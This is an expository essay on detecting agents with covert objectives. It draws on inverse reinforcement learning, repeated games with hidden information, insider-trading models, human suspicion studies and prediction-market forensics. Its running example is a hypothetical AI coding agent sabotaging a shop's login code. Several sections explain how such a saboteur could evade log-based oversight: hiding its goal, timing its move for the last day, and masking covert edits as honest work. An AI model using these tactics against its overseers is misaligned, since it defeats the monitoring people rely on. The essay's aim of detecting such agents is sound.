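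Any policy could come from a perfect planner that is rewarded for doing what the agent did. It could equally come from a planner that always chooses the worst available action, combined with the opposite rewards. Or the agent might have no preferences, and a planner that produces these actions regardless of reward. More data can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict the same action in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The reasonable one, in which the agent has sensible goals and some specific weaknesses, may well be more complicated, so choosing the simplest explanation may not find it.

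Fairly modest assumptions about competence exclude many of the absurd explanations. An observer who assumes only that agents do better than chance at getting what they want can rule out the planner that always chooses the worst action and the one that ignores rewards. If the observer also assumes that agents care about outcomes and not about performing particular actions, they can rule out a reward for simply doing what the agent did. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some such assumptions are necessary, but argue that an observer can't derive them from the behaviour.

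In the shop, the rest of the log can help the observer tell a skilled saboteur from a careless colleague. If the agent that weakened the login check has repaired forty similar checks without a mistake, carelessness is a less convincing explanation. This assumes that skill carries over from one job to the next, but that is much easier to accept than an assumption about what the agent wants. Competence doesn't settle the value of V, however, because both agents in the table above are perfectly competent.

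### When other agents are part of the environment

In a shared environment, an agent's best action depends on what the others do. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) handles this by inferring one agent's rewards at a time. It holds the other agents' policies fixed at the behaviour recorded in the log and treats those agents as part of the environment, so that ordinary IRL applies.

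They tested this on Keep-Away, a simulated game in which one player tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to push it away. They trained new players on the recovered rewards and measured their regret, which is the most either player could gain under the true rewards by changing its own policy. The regret was 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the players in the original log and 41 for random play. But players that copied the recorded actions had a regret of 0.03, so good play in the same game is not evidence that the recovered rewards are the true ones.

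The game of chicken shows how wrong inferred rewards can be. Two drivers approach a junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Fu and colleagues gave their method a record in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. The method inferred rewards that depended only on each driver's own action: driver 1 received 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and driver 2 received 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving.

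These rewards explain the record perfectly, but they describe two drivers who both get what they want. In reality, driver 1 swerved only to avoid a crash and would have gone straight if driver 2 had been about to swerve, which never happened in the record. In the same way, an agent that leaves the login code alone only because a colleague is always working on it would appear to have no interest in that code.

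One remedy is to know the form of the reward function in advance. Fu and colleagues simulated auctions with four bidders, each of whom wanted to win the item for less than it was worth to them. The method had to estimate only the item's average value to each bidder, and its estimates came close to the true figures in all three types of auction tested. The researchers then used the recovered rewards to bid in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, and repeated the auction with opponents who valued the item less.

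| Bidder | Average payoff, original opponents | Average payoff, new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true rewards | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Recovered one number, the item's average worth | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Recovered a reward function of unrestricted form | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copies the original bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

With new opponents, the unrestricted reward function did slightly worse than copying. The single number worked almost as well as the true reward function, but only because the researchers already knew that bidders want to buy cheaply. An observer seeking a covert objective cannot assume that the agent's goal has the usual form.

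Another remedy is to watch the same agent with different companions. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what an agent wants for itself from its attitude to its teammates. They assume that each agent maximises

own reward + w × (average of its teammates' rewards)

The number w is the agent's level of altruism. A selfish agent has a w of 0, and an agent with a positive w wants its teammates to do well. An agent with a negative w is willing to give up some of its own reward to make them do badly, so estimating w is close to looking for a saboteur.

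An observer who sees only one group can't recover the agents' own rewards, even knowing every w, because the values of the states are still unknown. But new teammates change how the environment responds to an agent's actions, so they can serve as the second situation that Cao and colleagues require. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that this takes only one more agent than there are places in a group. If each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can work out every w exactly, and the agents' own rewards up to a constant. The result assumes unlimited data and agents whose choices follow a known rule.

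They tested the idea with limited data on randomly generated three-player games. Four agents took turns playing in groups of three, and the observer had 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in w was 0.35 when all the recordings came from one group, and 0.024 when the same number came from four groups. They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The error fell from 0.076 with one pair of chefs to 0.008 with all three pairs.

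These figures come from a method that assumes only that agents' policies are probably close to the best available. A second method, which assumes a specific rule for how agents choose, had an error of 0.040 in the three-player games with four groups. This supports the view that modest assumptions about competence can be enough to infer an agent's goal. But the simulated agents followed that rule, so neither method was tested on an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

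Mistaking one kind of motive for another can cause practical problems. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the recovered rewards to build kitchen assistants with any chosen level of altruism. When they instead used rewards from an earlier method, inferred from only one pair of chefs, making the assistant more altruistic did not help its partner and sometimes made things worse.

The shop's owner could rotate ten agents through different teams fairly easily, though 200,000 recorded steps is a lot of data to collect. The model's assumptions about motives are a bigger obstacle. It assumes that agents know one another's rewards and have the same attitude to every teammate, so it does not fit a saboteur with a grudge against one colleague. It also does not fit a saboteur that wishes its teammates well and means to harm only the owner or the customers, who are not players in the game, because that agent's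 w could be zero or even positive.

### Telling agents apart by their rewards

An observer who only wants to know which agents are alike does not need to recover their true rewards. In *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior*, Qiao and Beling (2013) run the same IRL algorithm on every agent's trace, then group the agents whose recovered rewards are similar.

In their first test, Qiao and Beling simulated 400 agents moving around a 10 × 10 grid. Half of the agents followed one policy and half another, with some random variation between individuals. Each trace lasted only six steps, usually too short for the agent to reach its destination. They scored the groupings by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when a grouping is unrelated to the true one and 1 when they match exactly.

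| Traces per agent | Grouped by recovered rewards | Grouped by raw states and actions (better of two methods) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

Sixteen traces of six steps give 96 actions per agent, so the recovered rewards were informative with a much smaller sample than the raw data were. However, the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal, as another IRL method scored only 0.05 with 200 traces.

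Their second test used the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The simulated employers followed one of three rules of thumb. One rule was to reject the first several applicants and then hire the next one who was better than everyone before. Every method tested identified each employer's rule with 100% accuracy.

Employers who used the same rule with different settings were harder to tell apart. For the rule just described, with 11 hiring rounds per employer, grouping by recovered rewards scored 0.69 and grouping by raw data scored 0.39. With 91 rounds, both were nearly perfect. For a rule based on counting promising applicants, grouping by raw data scored slightly higher with 91 rounds, at 0.69 against 0.65 for recovered rewards.

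Under two of the three rules, the employer's decision depended on a count of earlier applicants that Qiao and Beling left out of their model, so no reward function in that model could have described what those employers were doing. The recovered rewards were wrong, but they still helped to sort the employers, because those who behaved alike ended up with similar rewards.

Financial markets were one motivation for this work. Qiao and Beling write that interest in identifying new traders and algorithms from their trading actions is considerable, but that there is little hope of learning their precise strategies. They cite a 2012 study by Yang, Paddrik and colleagues on using behaviour to recognise high-frequency traders, whose programs trade at very high speed.

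Recognising a known type of agent is easier than discovering an unknown goal, because the ambiguity of IRL matters much less. Many reward functions fit each trace, but an algorithm that always chooses among them in the same way will tend to give similar answers for similar agents. The observer also has less to find out, since deciding which of three rules an employer follows requires only enough evidence to exclude the other two, whereas the reward function in the earlier example has 500 unknown numbers. Finally, the observer can use any difference in behaviour between the types, even one unrelated to their goals.

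A covert objective is unlikely to be a known type. Qiao and Beling had at least 100 agents of each type in their grouping tests, while the shop has at most one saboteur. Grouping agents by their rewards might separate the saboteur from the rest, but it might also separate any innocent agent with an unusual job. Elhadad and colleagues leave recognizing unlisted goals to future work.

The observer may at least notice that none of the listed goals fits. Masters and Sardina propose a formula for irrational agents in which confidence falls when an agent's actions are inefficient for every goal on the list, and they suggest treating very low confidence as a possible sign of deception. An agent in the shop that kept opening files irrelevant to all its assigned tasks could stand out this way. But if its assigned task is to repair the login page, the edits that serve its secret goal may also be a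 reasonable way to do the repair. Like the three steps east, they would fit both goals, so the observer's confidence in the innocent goal would not fall.

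## Agents that know they are being watched

An agent's secret edits may also make sense as an honest repair simply because the two goals happen to overlap. But an agent that knows someone will read its log can look for such overlaps and choose its actions partly for how they will appear, which makes the log weaker evidence. Hiding a goal also slows the agent's progress toward it, because the actions that best hide a goal are often not the ones that best serve it. Game theory gives the exact size of this loss in a few simple cases.

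### A secret that is best ignored

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, studied two players who repeat the same game many times when only one of them knows which game it is. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) surveys this work and begins with three small examples, one of which fits the online shop.

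Suppose an outsider could exploit a weakness in only one of two pages, the login page or the payment page. The covert agent knows which page is useful. The owner distrusts the agent but thinks each page is equally likely to be the useful one. Each day the agent edits one page and the owner restores one page from a clean copy. They choose at the same time, then each sees what the other did. The agent scores 1 if it edited the useful page and the owner restored the other one, and 0 otherwise. The owner loses whatever the agent gains.

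The agent scores 1 if it chooses the useful page and the owner restores the other one, and 0 otherwise. With the agent's choices as rows (login, payment) and the owner's as columns (restore payment, restore login), the agent's scores are [1 0; 0 0] when the login page is useful and [0 0; 0 1] when the payment page is.

If the game lasts one day, the agent should edit the useful page. The owner can only guess, so the agent expects to score 1/2. This plan does poorly over many days, because the owner learns from the first edit which page matters and restores that page every day from then on. The agent expects to score 1/2 on the first day and nothing after that.

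The agent could instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin each day to decide which page to edit. It then earns an average of 1/4 a day, whichever page the owner restores. The coin toss doesn't depend on the secret, so the owner learns nothing about the secret from the log, and the agent can keep earning at this rate indefinitely.

To see why the agent can't do better in the long run, let p be the owner's probability that the login page is the useful one. An agent that ignores its secret is in effect playing the average of the two games, [p 0; 0 1−p]. Its best policy is to edit the login page with probability 1−p, which guarantees it

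u(p) = p(1 − p)

a day. This is highest when p is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Any use of the secret moves the owner's belief away from 1/2 and so reduces what the agent can earn afterwards.

If the agent edits the useful page 60% of the time for one day, instead of 50%, it expects 0.30 that day, a gain of 0.05. But the owner's belief that the edited page is the useful one rises to 60%, and u(0.6) is 0.24, so the agent loses 0.01 on every later day. After about five days, it is worse off. The agent could keep leaking a little information at a time, but a probability can't keep changing forever. Aumann and Maschler's proof uses this fact to show that, in a long enough game, the agent must spend nearly every day acting almost as if it had no secret.

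Without a log, the agent would edit the useful page every day and average 1/2. The log therefore halves the damage, even though the owner's belief stays at 50%. No analysis of the log could distinguish the agent's two possible ways of behaving, because the Bhattacharyya distance between them is zero.

But the log restrains the agent only if the owner can act on what it shows. The agent holds back because a revealing edit on Monday would lower its score on Tuesday, which wouldn't happen if nobody opened the log until the project was over. The agent also has to know about the log. In this game, the owner would do better to watch in secret, because an agent that didn't know about the log would give itself away on the first day and score 1/2 in total until it caught on, while one that knew would score about 25 over 100 days.

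An agent's best strategy is less clear when it is unsure how much the owner suspects. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that Aumann and Maschler's results no longer hold in that case. In general, such a game has no value, meaning there is no single score that the agent can guarantee and the owner can hold it to.

### How well people keep such a secret

An agent that knows when the game will end can toss its coin until the last day and then edit the useful page, when what the owner learns no longer matters. Over n days, this plan earns an average of (n + 1)/(4n) per day. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) calculated in *Using or Hiding Private Information?* that no plan earns more in games of up to three days, and that in games of four or five days, using the secret a little earlier earns very slightly more.

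They also had people play the game for money at the University of Strasbourg. In 33 pairs, one player knew the secret, and in 23 other pairs neither did. Each pair played four games of each length from one to five rounds. The table gives the average score per round, with a success worth 1.

| Rounds | Theoretical value with the secret | Earned by players who knew the secret | Earned by players who did not |
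|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.309 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.210 |

The informed players failed to ignore what they knew. Their opponents, who should have learned nothing before the final round, chose the right response more often than chance. Even with this leak, players who knew the secret did better at every game length than players who didn't. The opponents probably failed to make full use of what they saw. They also responded too little to the evidence in a related game, where the informed player has a strong incentive to act openly.

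### Secrets worth revealing

With some other scores, the agent does best by using its secret openly. Renault gives the matrices [0 0; 0 −1] and [−1 0; 0 0]. An agent that plays the top row in the first game and the bottom row in the second always gets 0, the highest score available, whatever the observer does. If it ignored the secret, it would score 1/4 less per round.

In Renault's remaining example, the agent does best by revealing part of its secret, which is the game being played. The matrices are [4 0 2; 4 0 −2] and [0 4 −2; 0 4 2]. The agent averages 0 in the long run whether it uses its knowledge fully or ignores it. Its best strategy is to pick a row at random at the start, choosing the top one with probability 3/4 in the first game and 1/4 in the second, and play that row for ever. This earns it an average of 1 a round. After one round, the observer's probability for the first game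 moves from 50% to either 75% or 25%. It stays there however many more rounds the observer logs, because the agent only repeats the same row.

One rule covers all three examples. When the observer's belief is p, the agent can earn u(p) by ignoring its secret. By leaking information, the agent can split that belief into a higher one and a lower one, and earn the average of u at those two points. The agent's long-run value is therefore given by the lowest curve that lies on or above u and never dips below the straight line between any two of its own points. If u already has this shape, as p(1 − p) does, the agent should reveal nothing. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that the agent can secure the same amount under many ways of scoring a long game besides its average.

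*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes a player with private information who plays two games at once. If the games were separate, the player would do best to signal part of that information in one and reveal none in the other. But when they are played together, signals from the first game reveal information the player needs to hide in the second, so combining the two strategies doesn't secure the sum of the games' separate values. A covert agent may have the same difficulty if its secret matters to two colleagues who can both read the whole log.

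### Defending before the goal is clear

Inverse reinforcement learning, as described so far, assumes an agent that pursues its goal without caring who is watching. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) replaces this assumption with a game like Aumann and Maschler's, except that the players' actions also change the state of the environment. An attacker knows its own reward function, while a defender has only a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each, and loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender has to limit its losses while still unsure of the attacker's goal, even if it never identifies that goal.

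To update its beliefs with Bayes' theorem after each of the attacker's actions, the defender would need to know how likely an attacker with each possible goal was to take that action. The attacker won't reveal its policy, so Zhang and colleagues solve a second, related game that gives the defender a response to each observed action without requiring that policy.

They illustrate the benefit with one guard and a thief who visits either a museum or a gallery on each of two nights. A theft is worth 2/3 to the thief at the museum and 1/3 at the gallery, or half as much at either place if the guard is there. A guard who has studied a log from a time when the thief preferred the gallery goes there both nights, so the thief robs the museum twice and collects 4/3. A guard who starts with no opinion tosses a coin on the first night, and the thief can expect 1/2 from the museum. This guard sees where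 the thief went and waits at the museum on the second night, which holds the thief to 1/3 that night and an expected total of 5/6.

This thief does not try to hide its preference, although a feint would gain it more against the same guard. If the thief went to the gallery first, it would expect to take only 1/4 that night, but the guard would then wait at the gallery and leave the museum unguarded. The thief would take 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. A guard who expected feints would have to give the first visit less weight.

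Zhang and colleagues also simulated attacks on computer networks, using 20 random networks of each of five sizes and ten possible goals for the attacker. The attacker earned less on average against a defender that learned during the attack than against one that relied on past attacks. But the second defender was generally protecting against the wrong goal, so the comparison is better evidence of the danger of outdated beliefs than of how well a defender can detect a concealed goal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive defender does well because an attacker "can only deceive for so long" before it has to pursue its real objective. This is true of an attacker that has to reach a particular machine, but the agent with the two web pages can earn 1/4 a day without ever showing which page it wants.

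### Trades that the insider must disclose

A company insider who knows what a share is really worth also loses by revealing it. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model, in which the insider trades over several rounds alongside ordinary traders whose orders are random. A market maker sees only the total order in each round and sets the price to the share's expected value given that total. The random orders help hide the insider's orders, so the price moves only gradually towards the true value.

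US law requires company insiders to report their trades afterwards. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds this rule to Kyle's model, requiring the insider to disclose each trade before the next round begins. If the size of the trade depended only on what the insider knew, the first report would reveal the share's value and end the insider's profits. The insider therefore adds a random amount to its trade in every round except the last, and may even sell shares it knows are underpriced.

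The amount of noise in the insider's trades follows from formulas in *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues. In a market with ten rounds, noise accounts for 90% of the variance of the insider's first trade, half the variance of its ninth and none of the variance of its tenth. In each round, the insider's trade has the same variance as the ordinary traders' combined orders.

The noise preserves much, but not all, of the insider's profit. According to the formulas in *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011), an insider with two rounds of trading keeps about 81% of what it would earn without disclosure. This share falls towards half as the number of rounds increases. The market also learns faster with disclosure, despite the noise. After the first of two rounds, the variance in the market's estimate of the share's value has fallen by 50%,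 compared with 31% when the insider's trades stay private.

Adding noise makes sense only if the secret will still be useful later. Yan and colleagues found that an insider that expects plenty of new information in later rounds adds no noise and uses everything it knows at once. Rivals also make secrets harder to keep. Gong and Liu studied insiders who have the same information and must disclose their trades. These insiders also add noise, but if they trade often enough, all their information reaches the market almost immediately.

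Traders who manipulate prices face a similar choice between effect and concealment. In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman simulated a market and found that manipulation that escaped better detectors also had less effect on the market.

### What makes people suspicious

In these models, the observer reasons perfectly. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, tested how ordinary people respond to agents that hide their goals. They started from the distance-based formula for the probability of each goal and marked some goals as risky. They also used Masters and Sardina's radius, within which a goal is certain to rank first. For an agent that started at s, the radius around goal g is

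r(g) = ½ min [cost(g, g′) + cost(s, g) − cost(s, g′)]

where the minimum is over all the other goals g′. With these tools they defined three kinds of behaviour:

- **Obfuscation:** a risky goal is about as probable as some other goal.
- **Loitering:** the agent pauses or wanders, possibly retracing its steps, at about the distance r(g) from a risky goal.
- **Deception:** some other goal is at least as probable as the agent's real one.

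The definitions overlap. In the earlier grid example, an agent that has taken three steps east is equally likely to be going to either goal. If one of the goals is risky, the agent's position counts as obfuscation, and it also counts as deception if the agent means to hide where it is going. An honest agent taking its shortest route would look the same.

In the study, 30 participants gave 430 valid judgements on short videos. The videos showed warehouse robots that might steal boxes, hospital robots that might sabotage a scanner, and deliveries of chemicals that might combine into an explosive. Participants knew the agents might be aware of being watched. They could mark an agent as suspicious and later stop it, or declare it safe. They saw agents using the three kinds of concealment, as well as agents that went directly to a safe or dangerous goal.

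| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Steps before this | Distance from nearest risky goal at that point | Further actions before participants stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

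Concealment affected when people became suspicious but hardly affected whether they did. Deceptive agents took almost twice as many steps as direct ones before anyone marked them, and both deceptive and obfuscating agents got about three steps closer to a risky goal. People stayed suspicious of loitering agents for longest, watching them for about a quarter of their plan before stopping them, perhaps because these agents seemed to be up to something but never quite did it. These figures are averages, and responses varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 16.7 steps for deception.

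The high detection rates are partly due to the study's design. Four of the five behaviours ended at a dangerous goal, so someone who marked every agent as dangerous would have been right 80% of the time. Participants marked 88% of the dangerous agents and 23% of the safe ones. At those rates, if only one agent in 100 were dangerous, fewer than 4% of the marks would be correct. Participants were also much more likely to suspect innocent behaviour in the delivery task than in either of the others. The delivery task offered more possible actions and was harder to follow. A busy code repository probably resembles the delivery task more than it resembles a robot crossing a hospital ward.

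Researchers have also built agents that hide their reward functions from methods such as IRL, which usually makes the agents less efficient. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that some deceptive agents took routes more than four times as long as the direct one. The true destination still became clearer as an observer saw more of the route, even to a simple algorithm that did not account for deception. The 69 human observers, who knew that an agent might be hiding its destination, did worse than the algorithm, and their guesses were close to chance after a quarter of the route. At that stage they tended to favour the wrong destination even for honest agents, presumably because they expected a trick.

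### When concealment is cheap

The agent with the two web pages gives up half of its potential score because it needs to succeed day after day. A saboteur that needs to succeed only once can avoid this loss by behaving innocently until the last day and using its secret then, when the owner has no time to respond. Its chance of success is 1/2, the same as if there were no log.

Waiting becomes riskier if the agent does not know when it will be moved to another project. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that the owner moves it. An agent that plans to wait thirty days then has a 45% chance of losing its opportunity before it acts. The owner can create this risk without suspecting any particular agent, and it mainly affects agents that are putting something off.

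An agent loses nothing by hiding a covert objective when that objective calls for the same actions as the assigned task, as in the login repair, or when its trigger hasn't occurred. A message can also serve both the assigned task and the covert objective. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents may be able to coordinate in ways that even an observer who sees every message can't distinguish from harmless interaction.

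The agent is easiest to stop when its goal requires an action that no innocent agent would take, in a place where the observer can intervene. The deceptive robots in the hospital wandered convincingly, but near the scanner they had to head straight for it like any other saboteur. A guard beside the scanner could stop them there without having inferred their goal beforehand.

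## Evidence from financial markets

Most of the covert agents described so far were simulated or hypothetical. Financial markets record the behaviour of people with real secrets and a lot of money at stake, and court cases or compulsory filings sometimes reveal afterwards which of them knew something. Inferring hidden conduct from trades, prices and dates is known as forensic finance, also the title of a 2008 survey by the economist Jay Ritter.

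One way to detect misconduct in trading is to compare a suspect's record with an innocent benchmark, such as the results of random bets. Another is to check whether people trade suspiciously soon before news comes out. A third is to find a rule change that removed the opportunity for misconduct and see whether the suspicious pattern disappeared. Such rule changes are rare, but they can provide the most convincing evidence.

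### Backdated stock options

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares cost $20 on that day and $30 a month later, the executive can make $10 a share. A company could therefore enrich its executives by waiting a month and then backdating the grant to the day when the price was lowest.

If many companies pick option grant dates retroactively, share prices will tend to fall before the recorded dates and rise after them. David Yermack, in *Good Timing* (1997), found that prices did rise after grants, and suggested that executives were arranging to receive options shortly before good news. Erik Lie, in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), found that the stock market as a whole also tended to do worse before the grant dates and better afterwards. Yermack's explanation does not cover this, because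 executives may know when their own company will announce good news but can hardly predict the whole market. Picking the dates afterwards could produce the same pattern without any prediction.

Before 29 August 2002, US companies could wait weeks or months to report a grant. From that day they had to report it within two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. Randall Heron and Lie compared grants before and after the change in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?* (2007). The pattern was much weaker under the new rule. It vanished for grants reported within one day but persisted for those reported later, and it tended to be stronger the longer the delay.

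The new rule was part of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened corporate reporting in many other ways, so the weakening could have had another cause. The link with reporting delays is harder to attribute to other causes, because it appears among companies that were subject to the same law at the same time. Companies that report late may be careless or dishonest in other respects, but that would not make their share prices rise after the dates on their grants.

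This is strong evidence that backdating was common, but it does not identify the companies responsible. In a later paper, Heron and Lie estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23% of unscheduled grants made at the market price before the change, and 10% of those made afterwards. Any single well-timed grant could be innocent, because in a month with 21 trading days an honest grant has a one in 21 chance of falling on the day with the lowest price. Six such grants in a row would happen by luck about once in 86 million tries, so an observer can accuse a company with some confidence only if its grants repeatedly fall on the lowest-priced day.

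The owner of the online shop could use the same design by requiring a second agent to approve every edit to the login code. If one agent's unusual edits then stopped, that would suggest they had depended on nobody checking. Like locking the login code, this would be probing, whereas Heron and Lie could only wait for a regulator to change the rules.

### Trading before the news

Prediction markets are a good place to study timing. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract's price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. On Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, a public blockchain records every trade under the address of the trader's account, called a wallet. Anyone can read a wallet's complete betting history, even if its owner is anonymous.

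Some of these logs look incriminating. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir) describes six new wallets that made a total of about $1.2 million from bets that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. One wallet's first bet came 71 minutes before news of the strike broke, when the market price implied a 17% probability. That wallet made about $553,000.

A more systematic approach is to measure how far a contract's price moved before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, uses the score

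leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

A contract that opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news and then pays $1 has a score of 0.5. The score applies to a whole market, so a high value may show that information leaked without showing which trader used it. It could also mean that traders forecast the outcome well.

The method was usable in very few markets. Nechepurenko started with 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders might exist, such as military operations and regulatory decisions. The score could be calculated for only 88 of them, and it stayed stable for only 12 when the assumed time of the news moved slightly. Of 32 markets linked to publicly documented suspicions, only one was usable, and its score was close to zero. Many of the others depended on words such as "strike" or "custody", which made it hard to say exactly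 when the event had happened. A leak can also be hard to detect when a contract has a deadline, because prices tend to fall as the deadline approaches and nothing has happened.

Whether a bet looks suspicious can depend on which timestamps are right. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had flagged large, profitable bets on two US Senate races, placed before the release of polls that favoured the trader's candidates. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, matched the trader's blockchain deposits to trades on Kalshi, the other large platform. The match suggested that two of the bets might have been placed ten minutes after one of the polls was released. The trader also had a long history of large, risky trades, and kept the bets until election day, although an insider who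 knew only the poll results would have had good reason to sell when the polls moved the market.

### A search of two years of bets

Mitts and Ofir, both law professors, screened Polymarket's markets from February 2024 to February 2026, a total of more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They combined five signals into one score:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets;
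- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets;
- how profitable it was;
- how soon before the event the trader placed it;
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction.

They scored each wallet-market pair separately, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the rest. But this creates many more candidates, and so more chances for an innocent trader to look suspicious.

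The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimated the total "anomalous" profit at about $143 million. They also ran a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to estimate what chance alone would produce. The actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

They call $143 million a lower bound because the screen excludes sales and positions below $500 and would miss anyone who deliberately kept their bets small. It is a lower bound on unusual profits, but not necessarily on profits from stolen secrets, because some of the flagged traders may have been skilled or lucky. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts described the method as "just a statistical screen" and said that many of the informed trades concerned elections. Some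 traders had built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential race, and Mitts counts their conclusions as nonpublic information even though the traders had worked them out themselves.

The averages also suggest that most flagged bets were very different from the bets on the Iran strike. The study flagged about four pairs for every wallet it covered, and the average profit was about $680 a pair. According to Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026), the top 20 bets accounted for about $16 million, so the others averaged about $600 each.

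### Where a suspected insider ranked

One flagged account, "ricosuave666", made roughly $155,000 by betting on Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, then was inactive for seven months. Its gains closely matched those Israeli authorities attributed to a person they had charged with trading on military secrets. Business Insider reports that the account's most suspicious bet ranked only 3,662nd.

This puts it in the top 2% of the flagged pairs, so the score was useful. But an investigator who worked down the list at ten bets a day would take a year to reach it. Most of the top 20 bets were on the 2024 US election, and nobody could have known the result in advance because too many people decided it. The score ranks bets by how unusual and profitable they were, and a big bet on a presidential election can be both without any inside information.

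An observer could improve the ranking by considering who might have known the answer. A few people know the date of a military strike beforehand, but nobody knows the result of an election until the votes are counted. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) therefore focuses on military, corporate and regulatory markets, and uses sports, weather and election polling as comparison groups. However, a single case linked to criminal charges is not enough to measure how good any ranking is, because estimating AUROC would require many bets already known to be innocent or guilty.

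### Selecting winners and then counting wins

The 69.9% win rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because profitability was one of the five signals used in the screen. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, told Business Insider that a winning bet gets "disproportionately more weight" than a losing bet of the same type. A screen that favours winning bets will find a high win rate even among people with no inside information.

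If every bettor guessed and won half the time, but winning bets were 2.3 times as likely as losing ones to pass the screen, about 70% of the flagged bets would be winners. The win rate therefore can't be read as an independent check on the screen, although this doesn't mean that the traders Mitts and Ofir flagged were guessing.

The permutation test removes this problem if each shuffled data set goes through the full screen, including the profitability signal. If the test instead compares the selected bets with unselected random ones, some of the gap comes from the selection. A gap of 60 standard deviations does not rule this out, because with 210,718 independent bets one standard deviation is only about 0.1 percentage points, and a modest bias could produce an enormous result. The bets are also not independent, since everyone who backed the winner of the 2024 election won together.

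A win rate is also hard to interpret without prices. Someone who buys contracts at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time with no special knowledge. A cleaner test would flag bets without using profit, then compare their win rate with the prices paid. Leaving profit out of the screen would also help an observer who wants to act in time, because, as Nechepurenko notes, profit is known only after the market has settled.

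### Fewer, more specialised suspects

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a group of academics and investigators, defines a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. In an efficient market, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time. Only 14% of longshots won across Polymarket, but the group's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports win rates of 25% in political markets and 52% in military markets. It is hard to explain a 52% win rate at those prices by supposing that outsiders predict wars better than they predict other things.

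In August 2026, the group moved from analysing markets to analysing individual wallets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 longshots from 12,355 wallets. It classified 556 of the wallets as "Orcas", which bet on very few topics and win at least 75% of their longshots. The other wallets belonged to large, frequent traders ("Whales"), partly automated traders ("Bots") and everyone else.

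The group found 152 Orcas in military markets, which had won more than $8 million between them. Orcas had an average return of 132%, while Whales and Bots lost 2% and 1%. But the definition of an Orca accounts for most of this difference. A trader who pays 35 cents a share, bets the same amount each time and wins three-quarters of the bets makes a return of 114%, and the return is higher at lower prices.

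Traders can easily get short winning records by luck. If 1,000 people each place one longshot bet and 14% win, 140 will have a perfect record. Habits that don't depend on winning are more useful as evidence. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, more than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. They also bet more per longshot than the other groups and tended to cash out into ordinary money.

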